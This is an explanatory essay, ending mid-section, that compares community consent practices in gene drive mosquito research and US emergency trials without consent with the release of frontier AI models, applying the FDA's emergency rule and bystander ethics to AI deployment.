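# What community consent practices from gene drives and emergency trials offer frontier AI

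## What gene drives, emergency trials and frontier AI have in common

Community consent practices are procedures for seeking permission or advice from a population, or at least presenting plans to it, when researchers and developers cannot ask each member individually. Gene drive research and emergency medicine both rely on them. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. An emergency trial tests a treatment on people who are often too ill to agree to it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises a similar difficulty because releasing a model can endanger people who have no dealings with its developer.

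Suppose a research team wants to release modified mosquitoes in a West African village. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* reports that malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, most of them African children under five. Many residents may therefore welcome the release, but a resident who objects cannot keep the mosquitoes out of the village and can avoid the experiment only by moving away.

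A driver might arrive at an American hospital unconscious, with a brain injury from a crash, while the doctors there are testing a drug that works only if given at once. The driver cannot consent, and relatives who could decide instead are often out of reach (Brown, Dickert and Silbergleit, 2025, *Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Care Research*). Severely ill patients are often unable to consent. In one British intensive care trial, cited in *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, only 2.6% of the patients could give informed consent.

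For the third case, suppose a company releases an AI model that is good at finding flaws in software. A criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, or the model shuts them down by mistake during another task. The patients whose operations the hospital cancels may never have used an AI model, and they did not agree to anyone's terms of service.

The obstacle to consent differs in each case, so a procedure that addresses one may not address the others. The driver cannot answer, but the doctors could leave the driver out of the trial and give the usual treatment. The villager can answer, but the team cannot leave one household out. The hospital patients could have answered, but nobody knew beforehand whom the model would harm, and refusing to use it would not have protected them.

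### How a gene drive works

Mosquitoes, like people, carry their chromosomes in pairs and pass one of each pair to each offspring. A gene on only one chromosome of a pair therefore reaches half of the offspring on average. Most gene drives now being developed for malaria use CRISPR-Cas9, which combines an enzyme that cuts DNA (Cas9) with a guide RNA, a short molecule that directs the enzyme to a chosen site. Researchers insert the genes for both at that site on one chromosome. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, Cas9 cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place. The cell can repair the break by copying from the intact chromosome, including the drive, so both chromosomes then carry it. Sometimes, as *Gene-drive mosquitoes* describes, the cell instead joins the cut ends and does not copy the drive.

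Gene drives seldom fail in the laboratory. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (Habtewold, Lwetoijera et al., 2025) reports breeding experiments in which 94.2% of offspring inherited the modification when Cas9 was present, against 48.3% in the control crosses. *Compound effector genes suppress malaria parasite infections in gene-drive population modification strains* (Carballar-Lejarazú, Dong et al., 2026) reports inheritance rates of 95% to 100% in four strains.

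The difference between 50% and 95% inheritance compounds over generations. In a population of steady size, each pair of mosquitoes has on average two offspring that survive to breed. When a carrier of an ordinary modification mates with a wild mosquito, an average of 2 × 0.50 = 1 of those offspring carries the modification, so 100 released carriers still number about 100 after five generations. With a gene drive, the average is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, so 100 carriers become roughly 2,500 after five generations and 61,000 after ten. This arithmetic holds only while carriers are rare enough to mate almost always with wild mosquitoes, and it assumes that they breed as well as wild ones.

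Carriers may leave fewer offspring than wild mosquitoes do. Habtewold and colleagues bred modified females that laid fewer eggs and died sooner after a blood meal. If a carrier leaves only a fraction *w* of the offspring that a wild mosquito leaves, the number of carriers multiplies by 2 × 0.95 × *w* in each generation, so the drive still spreads as long as *w* is above about 0.53. An ordinary gene that reduces the number of offspring at all becomes rarer. A drive can therefore spread a trait that is bad for the mosquito, and some projects depend on this. Population suppression aims to reduce the number of mosquitoes, while population modification leaves them in place but stops them from passing on the malaria parasite. *A suppression-modification gene drive for malaria control* describes a strain that combines the two and that spread through entire caged populations.

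### The state of gene drive research in late 2026

No one is known to have released a gene drive organism in the wild. Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026) confirmed this for mosquitoes in March. Target Malaria is a not-for-profit research consortium developing gene drives to reduce mosquito populations, with core funding from the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving. It hopes to hold field trials of a drive by 2030 in an African country where malaria is endemic. It currently has no releases planned in Uganda, one of the countries where it works, according to Think Global Health.

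Target Malaria has so far released only modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, whose genetic change is inherited in the normal way or not at all. The males it released in Burkina Faso in 2019 were sterile, and Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* describes that trial as temporary by design. ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025) reports that the government ordered the project suspended after a second release there, of 16,000 males, in August 2025. The field evidence on how communities decide therefore comes from mosquitoes that could not spread a genetic change as a drive would. A village's agreement to such a release is weak evidence that it would agree to a drive, and weaker still that its neighbours would, because the earlier mosquitoes were unlikely to reach them.

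Tanzania has come closer than any other African country to having a gene-drive mosquito. Habtewold and colleagues installed a high-containment insectary at Bagamoyo, built in Spain inside two shipping containers. There they engineered a local mosquito strain to produce two antimicrobial peptides, one from a frog and one from the honeybee, which slow the malaria parasite's development inside the mosquito. They tested the strain against parasites from naturally infected children, whereas earlier work had used only laboratory parasites. The team split the drive between two strains, one carrying the peptides and the guide RNA and the other supplying Cas9, so neither can spread by itself. Popular accounts such as GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) call the result a gene-drive mosquito, while Target Malaria stated in March that no laboratory in Africa held gene-drive mosquitoes. The split design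 probably explains the disagreement. It also helps in seeking community agreement, because researchers can study the modification and discuss it with communities before anything self-spreading exists.

One of the project's leaders told a conference in June that a release in Tanzania could follow in five to seven years, and named Ukerewe Island as a suitable place for pilot trials (allAfrica, *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria*, 2026). Other preparations are at an earlier stage. In March, a Californian team made its first visit to Annobón, an island of Equatorial Guinea, to collect mosquitoes and scout sampling sites (UC Davis Vector Genetics Lab, *Launching a New Field Site*). In May, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to work on a regional plan for governing emerging genetic technologies (WHO Africa, *African countries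 chart path for safe use of emerging genetic technologies*).

### Why the United States made an exception for emergency trials

Before 1996, US regulations allowed no exception to informed consent for emergency research that carried more than minimal risk, according to *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children*. Patients still received untested treatments, because doctors had to treat them with something and much of standard emergency care had never gone through adequate controlled trials. When researchers did run such trials, some standard therapies turned out to be useless or harmful. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, gives this as the reason for allowing an exception in 1996 in its guidance *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011). *Research Without Consent* (Biros, 2003) recounts how emergency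 physicians led the push for the exception. FDA also wanted to make federal policies consistent and reduce confusion about when research could go ahead without consent, according to the final rule, *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996).

The result was the exception from informed consent, or EFIC, which took effect on 1 November 1996. It applies only to trials in life-threatening conditions that meet strict legal tests. Each trial needs written authorisation from the FDA and approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people. Sponsors have used it sparingly. *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness* counts a little over 40 trials in 25 years, with more than 40,000 patients in total. In Europe, by contrast, a directive on clinical trials required someone to consent on a child's behalf before any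 research began, and emergency research in children effectively stopped until some countries amended their laws.

### Who decides, and whether a "no" binds

People use the words consent, agreement, consultation, disclosure and acceptance loosely, and a developer can easily offer one under the name of another. The five differ in who decides and whether a refusal stops anything.

Informed consent is permission from an individual who understands what will happen and is free to refuse. A "no" is final for that person. The ability to consent comes in degrees. Brown and colleagues describe many emergency patients who could make only a partly informed decision. Gene drive research still uses individual consent. World Health Organization guidance treats it as unsuitable for an open mosquito release but requires it where researchers take samples or data from people. In the Tanzanian villages, parents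 signed for the children whom Habtewold and colleagues tested for malaria, and the children gave spoken assent.

Community agreement is permission given on behalf of a group, on terms negotiated with the group, for an activity its members cannot individually avoid. The term comes from an expert workshop on gene drive research in Africa, reported in *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021). Participants avoided "consent" because it suggests individual rights, and "acceptance" because they thought it gave people too little part in setting the terms. They also did not adopt free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), a collective right to grant or withhold permission that developed mainly for Indigenous peoples, partly because Target Malaria was not working in areas with recognised Indigenous peoples.

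Under community agreement, the group decides through representatives it helps to choose. It should be able to stop the project in its area by refusing, and it can end the agreement later, but a single resident cannot stop the project this way. The workshop's definition calls for informed approval from "all relevant stakeholders". This cannot be taken literally, because the participants also planned for residents who would keep objecting, and hoped that these people could at least accept the procedure. Target Malaria co-organised the workshop, and the organisers invited people from their own professional networks, so the definition is best read as a developer's working standard. The right to end an agreement would also protect a village less with a gene drive than with the mosquitoes released so far, because the village could stop further releases but could not recall a drive that had already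 spread.

Community consultation means asking a group for its views before someone else makes a decision. In an EFIC trial, the IRB hears the community's views and then approves the trial, requires changes or rejects it. A hostile public meeting may sway the IRB but does not bind it. FDA says explicitly that consultation is not community consent, and that no community can consent for its members.

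FDA thus rules out for emergency trials the kind of collective permission that gene drive researchers seek. The two positions can be reconciled, because a trial gives a drug to a particular patient, who has a personal right to refuse it that neighbours cannot waive. A mosquito release is not aimed at any particular person, and some of the workshop's participants argued that everyone in the area is a bystander. People whom an AI model might harm are mostly in the same position as those living near a release, so community agreement suits their case better than individual consent, at least in principle.

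Public disclosure means telling the affected communities about a trial before it starts and reporting the results afterwards. It gives the public no part in the decision, and FDA describes it as a one-way transfer of information. It can still be useful to someone who wants to refuse, if the trial lets people opt out, either by refusing in advance or by withdrawing later.

Mere acceptance is even weaker. People accept something when they put up with it, whether or not anyone asked them, and they can refuse only by complaining or resisting. A village that has never heard of a release accepts it in this sense.

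A decision is legitimate when it gives the people it binds, including those who disagree, reason to accept it. Someone who argued against a release and lost may have such a reason if the hearing was honest and the objection could have changed the result. Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, asks what researchers owe to people whom a release could affect but whose consent they do not seek. A large part of what they owe is a legitimate decision, and a village's silence is poor evidence that the decision was legitimate.

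### Where the three cases part

| | Gene drive release | EFIC trial | Frontier AI release |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Everyone where the mosquitoes spread, possibly in several countries | About 1,000 patients per trial on average | Potentially whole societies, including non-users |
| Reversibility | Low: the drive sustains itself | The trial can stop; a dose already given stays given | A company can switch off its own service but cannot recall a model that others have downloaded |
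| Who benefits | People at risk of malaria, objectors included | Possibly the patient; future patients | Mainly users; others indirectly |
| Who profits | No one directly, where the developer is a non-profit | The maker of a successful product | The developer and its investors |
| Must a regulator approve? | Yes | Yes: FDA, as well as an IRB | No general requirement in the United States |

In the two medical cases, the people who bear the risk are roughly those who could benefit. EFIC requires a trial to offer the prospect of direct benefit to the patients in it. The match is imperfect, however. Brown and colleagues observe that trauma trials enrol more people from racial and ethnic minorities because injuries are more common in the poorer districts where these groups are concentrated. A successful treatment, by contrast, helps patients everywhere. Think Global Health also raises the concern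 that a drive could cross into a country that never agreed to it. The match is looser still for frontier AI. People may bear part of the risk of a model but get little or no benefit from it, and the company that asks for their agreement makes money if they give it.

The last row of the table may matter most in deciding what frontier AI can borrow. In both older fields, community consultation supplements a regulator's decision. An IRB that hears strong objections can refuse the trial, and a biosafety agency can refuse a release even if the village agrees to it. Where no outside body has to approve an AI model, a developer that consults a community also decides what to do with the answers.

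## When acting without individual consent can be justified

Researchers who seek a community's consent instead of asking each person in it need a good reason. Emergency researchers argue that their patients cannot answer in time, and gene drive researchers argue that one resident's refusal should not decide the matter for everyone else. A company that releases a frontier AI model would need to use one of these reasons or give another.

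### The conditions for an emergency trial

Under the EFIC rule, 21 CFR 50.24, an IRB decides whether a trial may go ahead without consent. The IRB must find and document that the trial meets every condition, and a licensed physician with no other role in the trial must agree. FDA explained most of the conditions in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996), where it answered about 90 public comments on its proposal.

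The patients must be in a life-threatening situation. People who are likely to die under existing care have the most to gain from getting a promising treatment quickly. The FDA accepts stroke and head injury, even when death is not minutes away, because doctors cannot yet tell who will survive when treatment might help. It excludes patients in long-term comas because researchers can wait for someone authorized to decide for them.

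Available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial must be necessary to find out whether the new treatment is safe and works. Otherwise, a patient enrolled in the trial could miss out on a good treatment. The FDA expects most trials to give everyone standard care and add the new treatment for some. Patients who receive only standard care are then no worse off than if there had been no trial.

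Researchers may enrol a patient without consent only if the patient is too ill to give it, the treatment has to start before a legal representative could give it, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand. The last condition prevents researchers from skipping consent when they could have asked in advance. For example, researchers studying a known and serious complication of an operation may be able to ask patients before surgery. They may then enrol only those who agreed, not those who refused or never decided.

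Taking part must also offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other preclinical studies. The risks must be reasonable given the patient's condition and the standard treatment. FDA calls direct benefit the basic rationale for the rule. It acknowledged that society gains knowledge from these trials, but wrote that this is "not the basis for the exception". Because the IRB, rather than the patient, judges whether the risk is worth taking, FDA wants more assurance than in ordinary research that the treatment is promising.

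Even if a trial would benefit its patients, researchers may use the exception only if they could not practicably run the trial without it. If they can get sound results from consenting patients alone, without bias or undue delay, they must do so. One commenter objected that this keeps promising treatments from people merely because they cannot consent. FDA replied that nobody has a right to a place in a trial, and that a patient's own consent is preferable to a representative's, which is preferable to none.

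The trial plan must state, based on scientific evidence, how long treatment can wait. Researchers commit to using that time to look for a legal representative and ask for their consent. If they find none, they try to reach another family member, who can object. They must report these efforts to the IRB, because commenters feared that researchers would otherwise hardly try. The FDA refused to accept deferred consent, which is permission given after treatment, because by then nobody can prevent the treatment.

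The remaining conditions are added protections, which FDA based on the Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics. The report holds that people who are less able to decide for themselves are entitled to protection according to the risk and the likely benefit. Researchers must consult the community, disclose the trial publicly before and after, and set up an independent data monitoring committee. They must also tell patients about the trial as soon as they can and let patients leave without penalty. An IRB that rejects a trial must give its reasons in writing. The sponsor must send those reasons to FDA and to other IRBs reviewing the same or a substantially equivalent trial, so it cannot seek approval from a more lenient IRB without disclosing the rejection.

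Sixteen of the comments opposed the rule, and some objectors invoked Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union. The Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to American Indians and Alaska Natives, supported the rule's intent but was concerned about why consent might be missing. Researchers may fail to get a relative's consent because the family has no telephone, or because the family distrusts research and would refuse. The Service thought a waiver could be fair in the first case but would wrong a community where many people would refuse. FDA agreed and said it would not consider a rule that waived consent where people would refuse if asked.

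### Why mosquito researchers do not ask every resident

A mosquito release could not qualify under the EFIC rule, because the residents are conscious and researchers know where they live. Gene drive researchers instead argue from the purpose of consent. *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* (Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues, 2017) describes consent as a way for people to authorise acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Giving someone an experimental drug without consent would normally be battery, whereas a mosquito release targets nobody in particular.

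Under the definition Kolopack and colleagues adopt, people become research subjects when researchers treat them or take data from them directly, deliberately change their surroundings so as to affect them directly, question them to collect data, or obtain identifiable private information about them. Researchers running a mosquito trial would therefore normally need consent to take blood, conduct a survey, or record a particular home as a place where they release or collect mosquitoes. They would not need it from someone who merely lives nearby. Singh reports that the first edition of the World Health Organization's guidance, from 2014, took the same view and set out three levels of permission: individual consent where it applies, community authorisation, and government approval.

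The definition fits a gene drive less well than it fits the mosquitoes released so far. Kolopack and colleagues rely partly on the fact that most trials will release males, which do not bite, but a drive also passes to the males' biting daughters. In addition, the purpose of the release is to change residents' chance of catching malaria. In a trial in rural Pakistan, researchers sprayed homes with insecticide. Singh counts the residents as research subjects because the spraying deliberately changed their environment. The sprayers had to enter people's homes, which is a real difference, but it is hard to see why spraying a bedroom against mosquitoes makes its occupant a research subject when releasing modified mosquitoes that will fly into the same bedroom does not.

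The argument about vetoes is stronger, because it holds even if the residents are research subjects. The Pakistani trial covered 180 square kilometres in nine sectors, each with about 2,000 people. Residents could hardly have avoided the spraying, so an individual refusal would have achieved nothing unless it stopped the trial for everyone. The researchers obtained permission from village elders instead of from each resident.

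If any single refusal could stop a trial, almost no trial of this kind could take place. Suppose a village has 1,000 residents and each is 99% likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

A veto can also endanger other people. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, imagines someone who slightly endangers pedestrians by going for a drive and slightly endangers the downstairs neighbour by staying at home, because the floor might collapse. The pedestrians and the neighbour cannot all have a right to forbid the risk, because the person has to do one or the other. Similarly, in a village with malaria, a resident who blocks an effective mosquito release leaves the neighbours exposed to the disease. WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) says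 that decisions should take account of the harm from keeping things as they are, as well as the risks of a new method.

In *Community engagement and field trials of genetically modified insects and animals*, Neuhaus concludes that informed consent from people living near a release is "neither necessary nor sufficient". Neuhaus proposes community advisory boards and public forums for deliberation, and argues that these can respect residents even when some of them disagree with the result. The justification for acting without individual consent then depends on whether the collective procedure is legitimate.

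Researchers have sometimes asked every household anyway. Singh describes releases of mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that interferes with the spread of dengue. In Cairns, Australia, the team asked all households in the release areas for written consent, and 97% gave it. On Tri Nguyen Island in Vietnam, more than 95% of households agreed. Asking everyone is therefore feasible in a small area, but in Cairns a refusal did not stop the releases elsewhere in the neighborhood. The team released no mosquitoes at the homes of those who refused or at adjacent properties, and offered them traps. The insects could still fly in from further away, so the consent process gave people much less control over their exposure than over what researchers did on their land.

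That kind of control becomes harder to offer as trials grow. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, the recommendations of a scientific working group, suggests considering an opt-out model for large trials, in which researchers may proceed with anyone who does not refuse. It also calls for giving households meaningful opportunities to decline. A household could refuse releases or traps on its property, but it could not keep out mosquitoes carrying a self-spreading drive.

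### The case for asking anyway

Moloo (2018), who interviewed villagers in Burkina Faso before the first release there, rejects this reasoning. Target Malaria had said that obtaining consent from every affected person was logistically impossible. Moloo replied that consent is both hard to obtain and essential because a gene drive could reach a vast number of people, with ecological and health effects that nobody fully knows. Winds 40 to 290 metres above the ground can carry mosquitoes hundreds of miles, so people far from the release point also have a stake.

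Residents of the Florida Keys made a similar demand in 2016, when a mosquito control agency planned to release genetically modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. Kolopack and colleagues report that "No Consent" signs went up around the proposed site and that residents told the agency's board that a release without their informed consent would violate human rights. Almost 170,000 people signed a petition against the plan. Many people evidently expect a say over what researchers release around their homes, whether or not they count as research subjects.

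Moloo is right that inconvenience is a poor excuse for not asking people, and that the case for asking grows with the number exposed. But the objection does not answer the argument about vetoes. The more people a release reaches, the more certain it is that someone will refuse, so requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban. It would also ban much existing mosquito control, including spraying whole districts. The United Nations agreement that Moloo cites calls only for the free, prior and informed consent of potentially affected communities, which a community can give collectively. The objection better supports seeking wider and stronger community agreement. Researchers should seek it wherever the mosquitoes are likely to go, and should need more of it for a drive than for sterile males.

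Some experts on health policy take a position between Moloo's and the researchers'. *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies* reports interviews with experts in three countries, who discussed modified mosquitoes as one example. Where they saw a personal risk that people could not opt out of, they wanted researchers to hold at least a community dialogue or survey, and some favoured a referendum. A Tanzanian doctor thought it right to involve people in all cases, because a release may affect them directly or indirectly. These interviews show how experts reason, but not what residents would choose.

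### What researchers owe to bystanders

Whether researchers can act without a resident's consent depends largely on whether the resident is a research subject or a bystander. International guidelines quoted by Singh let an ethics committee waive a subject's consent only if the research has important social value, would not be feasible without the waiver, and poses no more than minimal risk. A first gene drive release might well not meet the minimal-risk requirement, since nobody has observed a drive in the wild. None of the three requirements applies to bystanders.

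Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, defends treating research subjects and bystanders differently. Researchers use subjects as a means of carrying out the research, so they normally need subjects' consent before exposing them to a substantial risk. Researchers may also endanger bystanders, but without using them. Suppose a doctor infects a volunteer to test a vaccine, and the volunteer then infects a neighbour. The study needed the volunteer's infection but not the neighbour's. Walen concludes that researchers can more often expose bystanders than subjects to a similar risk without their consent.

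This may be little comfort to the neighbour, who is just as ill as the volunteer and had no chance to refuse. Steel notes that current US rules set no specific limit on the risks researchers may impose on people outside a study. In UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, the bioethicist Seema Shah likewise complains that some kinds of bystander have some protection, but there is no systematic way to protect them all.

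An ethics panel faced this problem when scientists proposed to infect volunteers with the Zika virus, which could have spread to other people. In its report, which Steel quotes, the panel held that researchers must reduce the risk to third parties to "near-zero", because these people could not know about it, consent to it or protect themselves. Members of the panel explained in an account published by the Hastings Center that such a study could be justified in principle but was not at that time, because it was unclear that it would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk to volunteers and bystanders. The panel thus accepted that researchers may act without a bystander's consent, but only if the risk is very low and the purpose is clear.

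Walen's distinction applies differently to early and later gene drive trials. In an early trial that only counts mosquitoes, the villagers are bystanders, because the researchers would learn just as much if nobody lived there. In a later trial that measures whether fewer people catch malaria, the researchers would need the villagers to live among the mosquitoes, and would be using them to obtain the result. The case for asking the villagers is therefore stronger in the later trial, even though the mosquitoes may be identical.

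### Whether an AI release is an experiment or ordinary commerce

The distinction matters for AI because the standards differ. US research rules typically allow only minimal risk to participants who have not consented, with EFIC as a narrow exception. US tort law, which lets people sue for harm, allows reasonable risks. A developer would therefore usually prefer to describe a release as the sale of a product.

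The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology into society is a kind of experiment, because some of its effects become known only through use. WHO says researchers can learn how well modified mosquitoes protect people only by testing the mosquitoes, including under natural conditions. An AI developer can test a model before release, but those tests cannot fully reproduce what millions of users, some of them criminals, will do with it. After release, the model affects people who never agreed to take part, while the developer watches what happens and uses what it learns to change the model or build the next one.

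The argument for treating the sale of AI access as ordinary commerce is that nearly every important product has had effects its makers did not foresee. The first car makers could not have predicted suburbs or traffic deaths, yet few people would say they needed the consent of every pedestrian. A company that sells access to an AI model is trying to gain customers rather than research findings. Its customers accept the terms, and courts can compensate other people for harm. Kolopack and colleagues' definition supports this view for most non-users. When a criminal's use of a model forces a hospital to cancel operations, no researcher has treated the patients, questioned them or collected their data. Users are in a different position if the company studies their conversations.

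Steel's argument about medical research could take the commercial case further. Steel argues that in a reasonably democratic state, researchers who obey the law already have the community's permission, because the community could have used its government to forbid or restrict their work. Asking the community directly may improve the research, but it is not usually a condition for going ahead. The same reasoning would apply to a company that releases an AI model lawfully in the United States.

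It would not cover everyone whom the model might harm. People in other countries had no vote on American law, and Steel accepts that some governments cannot speak even for all of their own people. Steel's everyday examples, such as noisy neighbours and careful drivers, also involve small risks, while the risk from frontier AI may be very large. For products known to be dangerous, democratic governments often require approval beforehand, as the FDA does for new drugs, and do not only let people sue afterwards. The commercial argument is therefore a good reason not to ask every non-user for consent, but a much weaker reason not to ask a public authority for approval.

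Calling a release an experiment would also bring some useful duties, such as stating in advance what would count as failure and publishing the results. Singh advises gene drive researchers not to copy two groups who experimented without asking anyone. Political scientists caused national outrage with an experiment on Montana voters in 2014, and scientists who seed clouds to change the weather have met lasting suspicion. A company that releases a risky model as a product rather than an experiment might do worse than these groups, because it could expose just as many people and have no plan for learning from the harm.

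### A frontier model release under the emergency rule

The EFIC rule is the most detailed legal test available for acting on people without their consent, although it was not written for AI. The table applies it to a general release of a frontier model, with the whole exposed population in place of the patients.

| EFIC condition | Frontier model release | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening situation | Most people exposed are in no immediate danger | No |
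| Existing treatments unproven or unsatisfactory | True of some problems that a model might help to solve, such as untreatable diseases | In part |
| Trial necessary to obtain valid evidence | Some effects appear only in wide use, but a general release has no comparison group | In part |
| People too ill to consent | Most can answer | No |
| Treatment must start before a representative can consent | The developer chooses the release date | No |
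| No way to identify people beforehand | Nobody can name the future victims, though likely groups, such as hospitals, are foreseeable | In part |
| Prospect of direct benefit | Likely for many users; uncertain for non-users | In part |
| Earlier studies support the benefit | Developers can test before release, but less is known about effects on non-users | In part |
| Risks reasonable for those exposed | Experts disagree about the size of the largest risks | Disputed |
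| Impracticable without the exception | True for non-users, but a developer could start with a limited group of consenting users | In part |
| Time window based on scientific evidence | No medical or scientific deadline exists | No |
| Consent sought wherever feasible | Users accept terms of service, which few read closely; nobody asks non-users | In part |
| Consultation, disclosure and independent monitoring | A developer can choose to provide them | Not by default |
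| People told afterwards, and free to leave | Victims may never learn that a model was involved, and non-users cannot leave | No |

A developer could object that the table reads the exception too literally and misses its purpose, which is to keep consent rules from delaying the search for treatments that could save lives. Malaria kills about 50,000 people a month. If a model helped scientists end it one month sooner, it would save roughly that many lives, most of them children who had never used AI. Non-users would also benefit if software companies used the model to repair flaws before criminals found them. WHO's principle that the harm of the status quo counts applies to AI as much as it does to mosquitoes. The exception also does not guarantee that each person benefits, since some patients in an emergency trial receive only standard care.

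This is a serious argument for releasing useful models quickly, but its conclusion depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10 chance of ending malaria a month sooner, saving 5,000 lives on average, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, for an average loss of 10,000 lives. The release then does more harm than good. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, the average loss falls to 1,000 lives and the release does more good than harm. Both sets of figures are invented, and a developer that profits from release is poorly placed to choose between them on everyone's behalf.

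FDA also ruled out this justification for the exception. Its rule does not let researchers endanger one person because others will gain, even if the total gain outweighs the harm. A patient with a severe brain injury may reasonably be given a risky drug because that patient is likely to die without a better treatment. The hospital patient whose operation is cancelled was not in any danger that the AI model could have saved them from. That patient may benefit from AI one day, but so may people who took no risk.

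The developer's claim of urgency is weaker still. In an emergency trial, the patient's injury sets the deadline, and researchers must show with scientific evidence how long it is. An AI developer's deadline comes largely from its competitors. Developers who created the urgency by racing each other cannot fairly use it to justify not asking the people they endanger. A single company may reply that it cannot end the race alone and that a less careful rival would take its place. That might excuse continuing to build models, but it hardly explains why the company consulted nobody. Emergency researchers may have only minutes or hours to treat each patient, yet the FDA still requires them to finish consulting the community before the trial begins.

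A company might also avoid asking because it expects people to say no, in which case the Indian Health Service's criticism applies directly. FDA allowed researchers to proceed without consent when they could not ask people, but refused to allow this as a way to avoid an unwelcome answer. If surveys or public meetings suggested that most of the people exposed would reject a release, the EFIC rule would not support a developer going ahead.

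A frontier model release therefore fails the emergency test, but so does a mosquito release, which many ethicists still think can be justified. The argument about vetoes suits AI better than the argument from emergency. A person who objects to a model cannot avoid living among people who use it, but it would be unreasonable to let that one person forbid it to everyone else. In the mosquito case, though, this argument replaces individual consent with a community decision, and a regulator can still refuse. A developer that cannot ask everyone has a good reason to seek a collective answer, but it has no such answer until some group or public body has had a real opportunity to refuse.

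## Who is affected, who speaks for them and when to ask

Somebody has to decide who belongs to a group before the group can refuse a release. Town borders settle this for most local decisions, but mosquitoes and software cross borders. The researchers or the company usually make the first proposal about who belongs, and they have an interest in the answer. They can get agreement easily by counting only one friendly village, but then neighbours who might have objected get no say. If they count a whole continent, they will probably never get agreement.

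### Communities, stakeholders and publics

The US National Academies advise the government on science. Their *Engaging Communities, Stakeholders, and Publics* (2016) divides the people whom gene drive researchers should involve into communities, stakeholders and publics. Communities live near enough to a possible release site to have a tangible and immediate interest in the project. Stakeholders have a professional or personal interest but may live far away, like the staff of a malaria charity. Publics have no such direct connection, but their hopes, fears and values matter in a democratic decision. The term is plural because researchers who talk of engaging "the public" only ever reach a part of it.

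Under an earlier definition, a community included at least the people who share the identified risks of the research. The committee thought this could exclude people who live near a release but cannot point to a particular danger, such as islanders living near modified mice. Where people live is also easier to establish than which risks they share. Defining a community by risk would give a lot of power to whoever lists the risks, because a researcher who overlooked a risk would also overlook the people exposed to it.

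Nearness does not always settle who should be involved. The committee asked whether researchers planning to release mice on an island should also involve the next island, tourists, taxpayers who funded the science, or people with religious objections to genetic engineering. It gave no general answer, but advised organisers to say openly whom they had left out and why. The method of asking also affects who takes part. Public hearings attract the most interested and best organised citizens, while opinion polls reach a wider range of people but give them little chance to learn about the subject first.

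Leaving people out can also make a project fail. The committee described a bed net distribution in Kenya that went badly because the nets were white and looked like burial shrouds. Many more people used the nets once the makers changed the colour.

The EFIC rule for emergency trials offers a second way to decide who is affected. Researchers must consult representatives of both the community where the trial will take place and the community its patients will come from. FDA's guidance treats the first as a geographic area, such as the city around a hospital, and the second as people who share some characteristic with the future patients, usually a higher risk of the condition. In a stroke trial, the second community might include people with high blood pressure and survivors of earlier strokes. In a trial for crash injuries, it includes almost everyone, so the two communities are largely the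 same. Researchers who consult both communities may still miss some people, such as a lorry driver passing through the city, and the people who answer their surveys may not resemble either community.

### Release sites and monitoring areas

The African workshop that defined community agreement in 2021 also distinguished affected communities from the general public. Thizy and colleagues report that it divided affected communities into those at release sites, where researchers release mosquitoes, and those in monitoring areas, where researchers only track how far the mosquitoes have spread. Participants wanted researchers to inform and involve people in both, but suggested that researchers could work in monitoring areas mainly through local authorities, who would pass on information, collect responses and perhaps broker an agreement. Researchers would inform the general public and hold an open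 dialogue with it, but might not need its agreement.

This division suits sterile males, because few would reach the monitoring area and none would leave descendants there. It suits a gene drive less well, because if the drive works, people in the monitoring area may have the same mosquitoes as the release site a few seasons later, despite having had less say in the decision. The participants recognised that the relevant communities could change as a drive spread.

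Workshop participants also wanted communities to help draw their own boundaries and choose their own representatives. This is partly circular, because researchers have to approach somebody before they can ask where the community ends. They usually start with elders, headmen or elected officials, who may neglect the concerns of women, ethnic minorities or disabled people, so the workshop recommended studying local power relations first. The village of Bana in Burkina Faso had to settle who would speak for it before the country's first release of genetically modified mosquitoes.

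Workshop participants did not work out what should happen if a trial covers many communities and some of them refuse. They agreed that the communities would need a legitimate way to deliberate together, but considered this "not urgent" because trials on that scale were unlikely in the medium term. That is reasonable for mosquitoes that die out, but with a self-spreading drive, even a small first release could eventually reach all of those communities, so they would need a way to settle their disagreement before that release.

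### What free, prior and informed consent would add

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) would give affected communities a stronger position than consultation does. It originally applied to decisions that threatened to remove Indigenous peoples from their land. *Articulating ‘free, prior and informed consent’ (FPIC) for engineered gene drives* (George, Kuiken and Delborne, 2019) sets out what each word requires, following a United Nations workshop. "Free" means without coercion or manipulation, and "prior" means before the activity begins. "Informed" means that the community is told the activity's purpose, size, duration, reversibility and likely effects. "Consent" means that the community approves after talks in which it took part as an equal.

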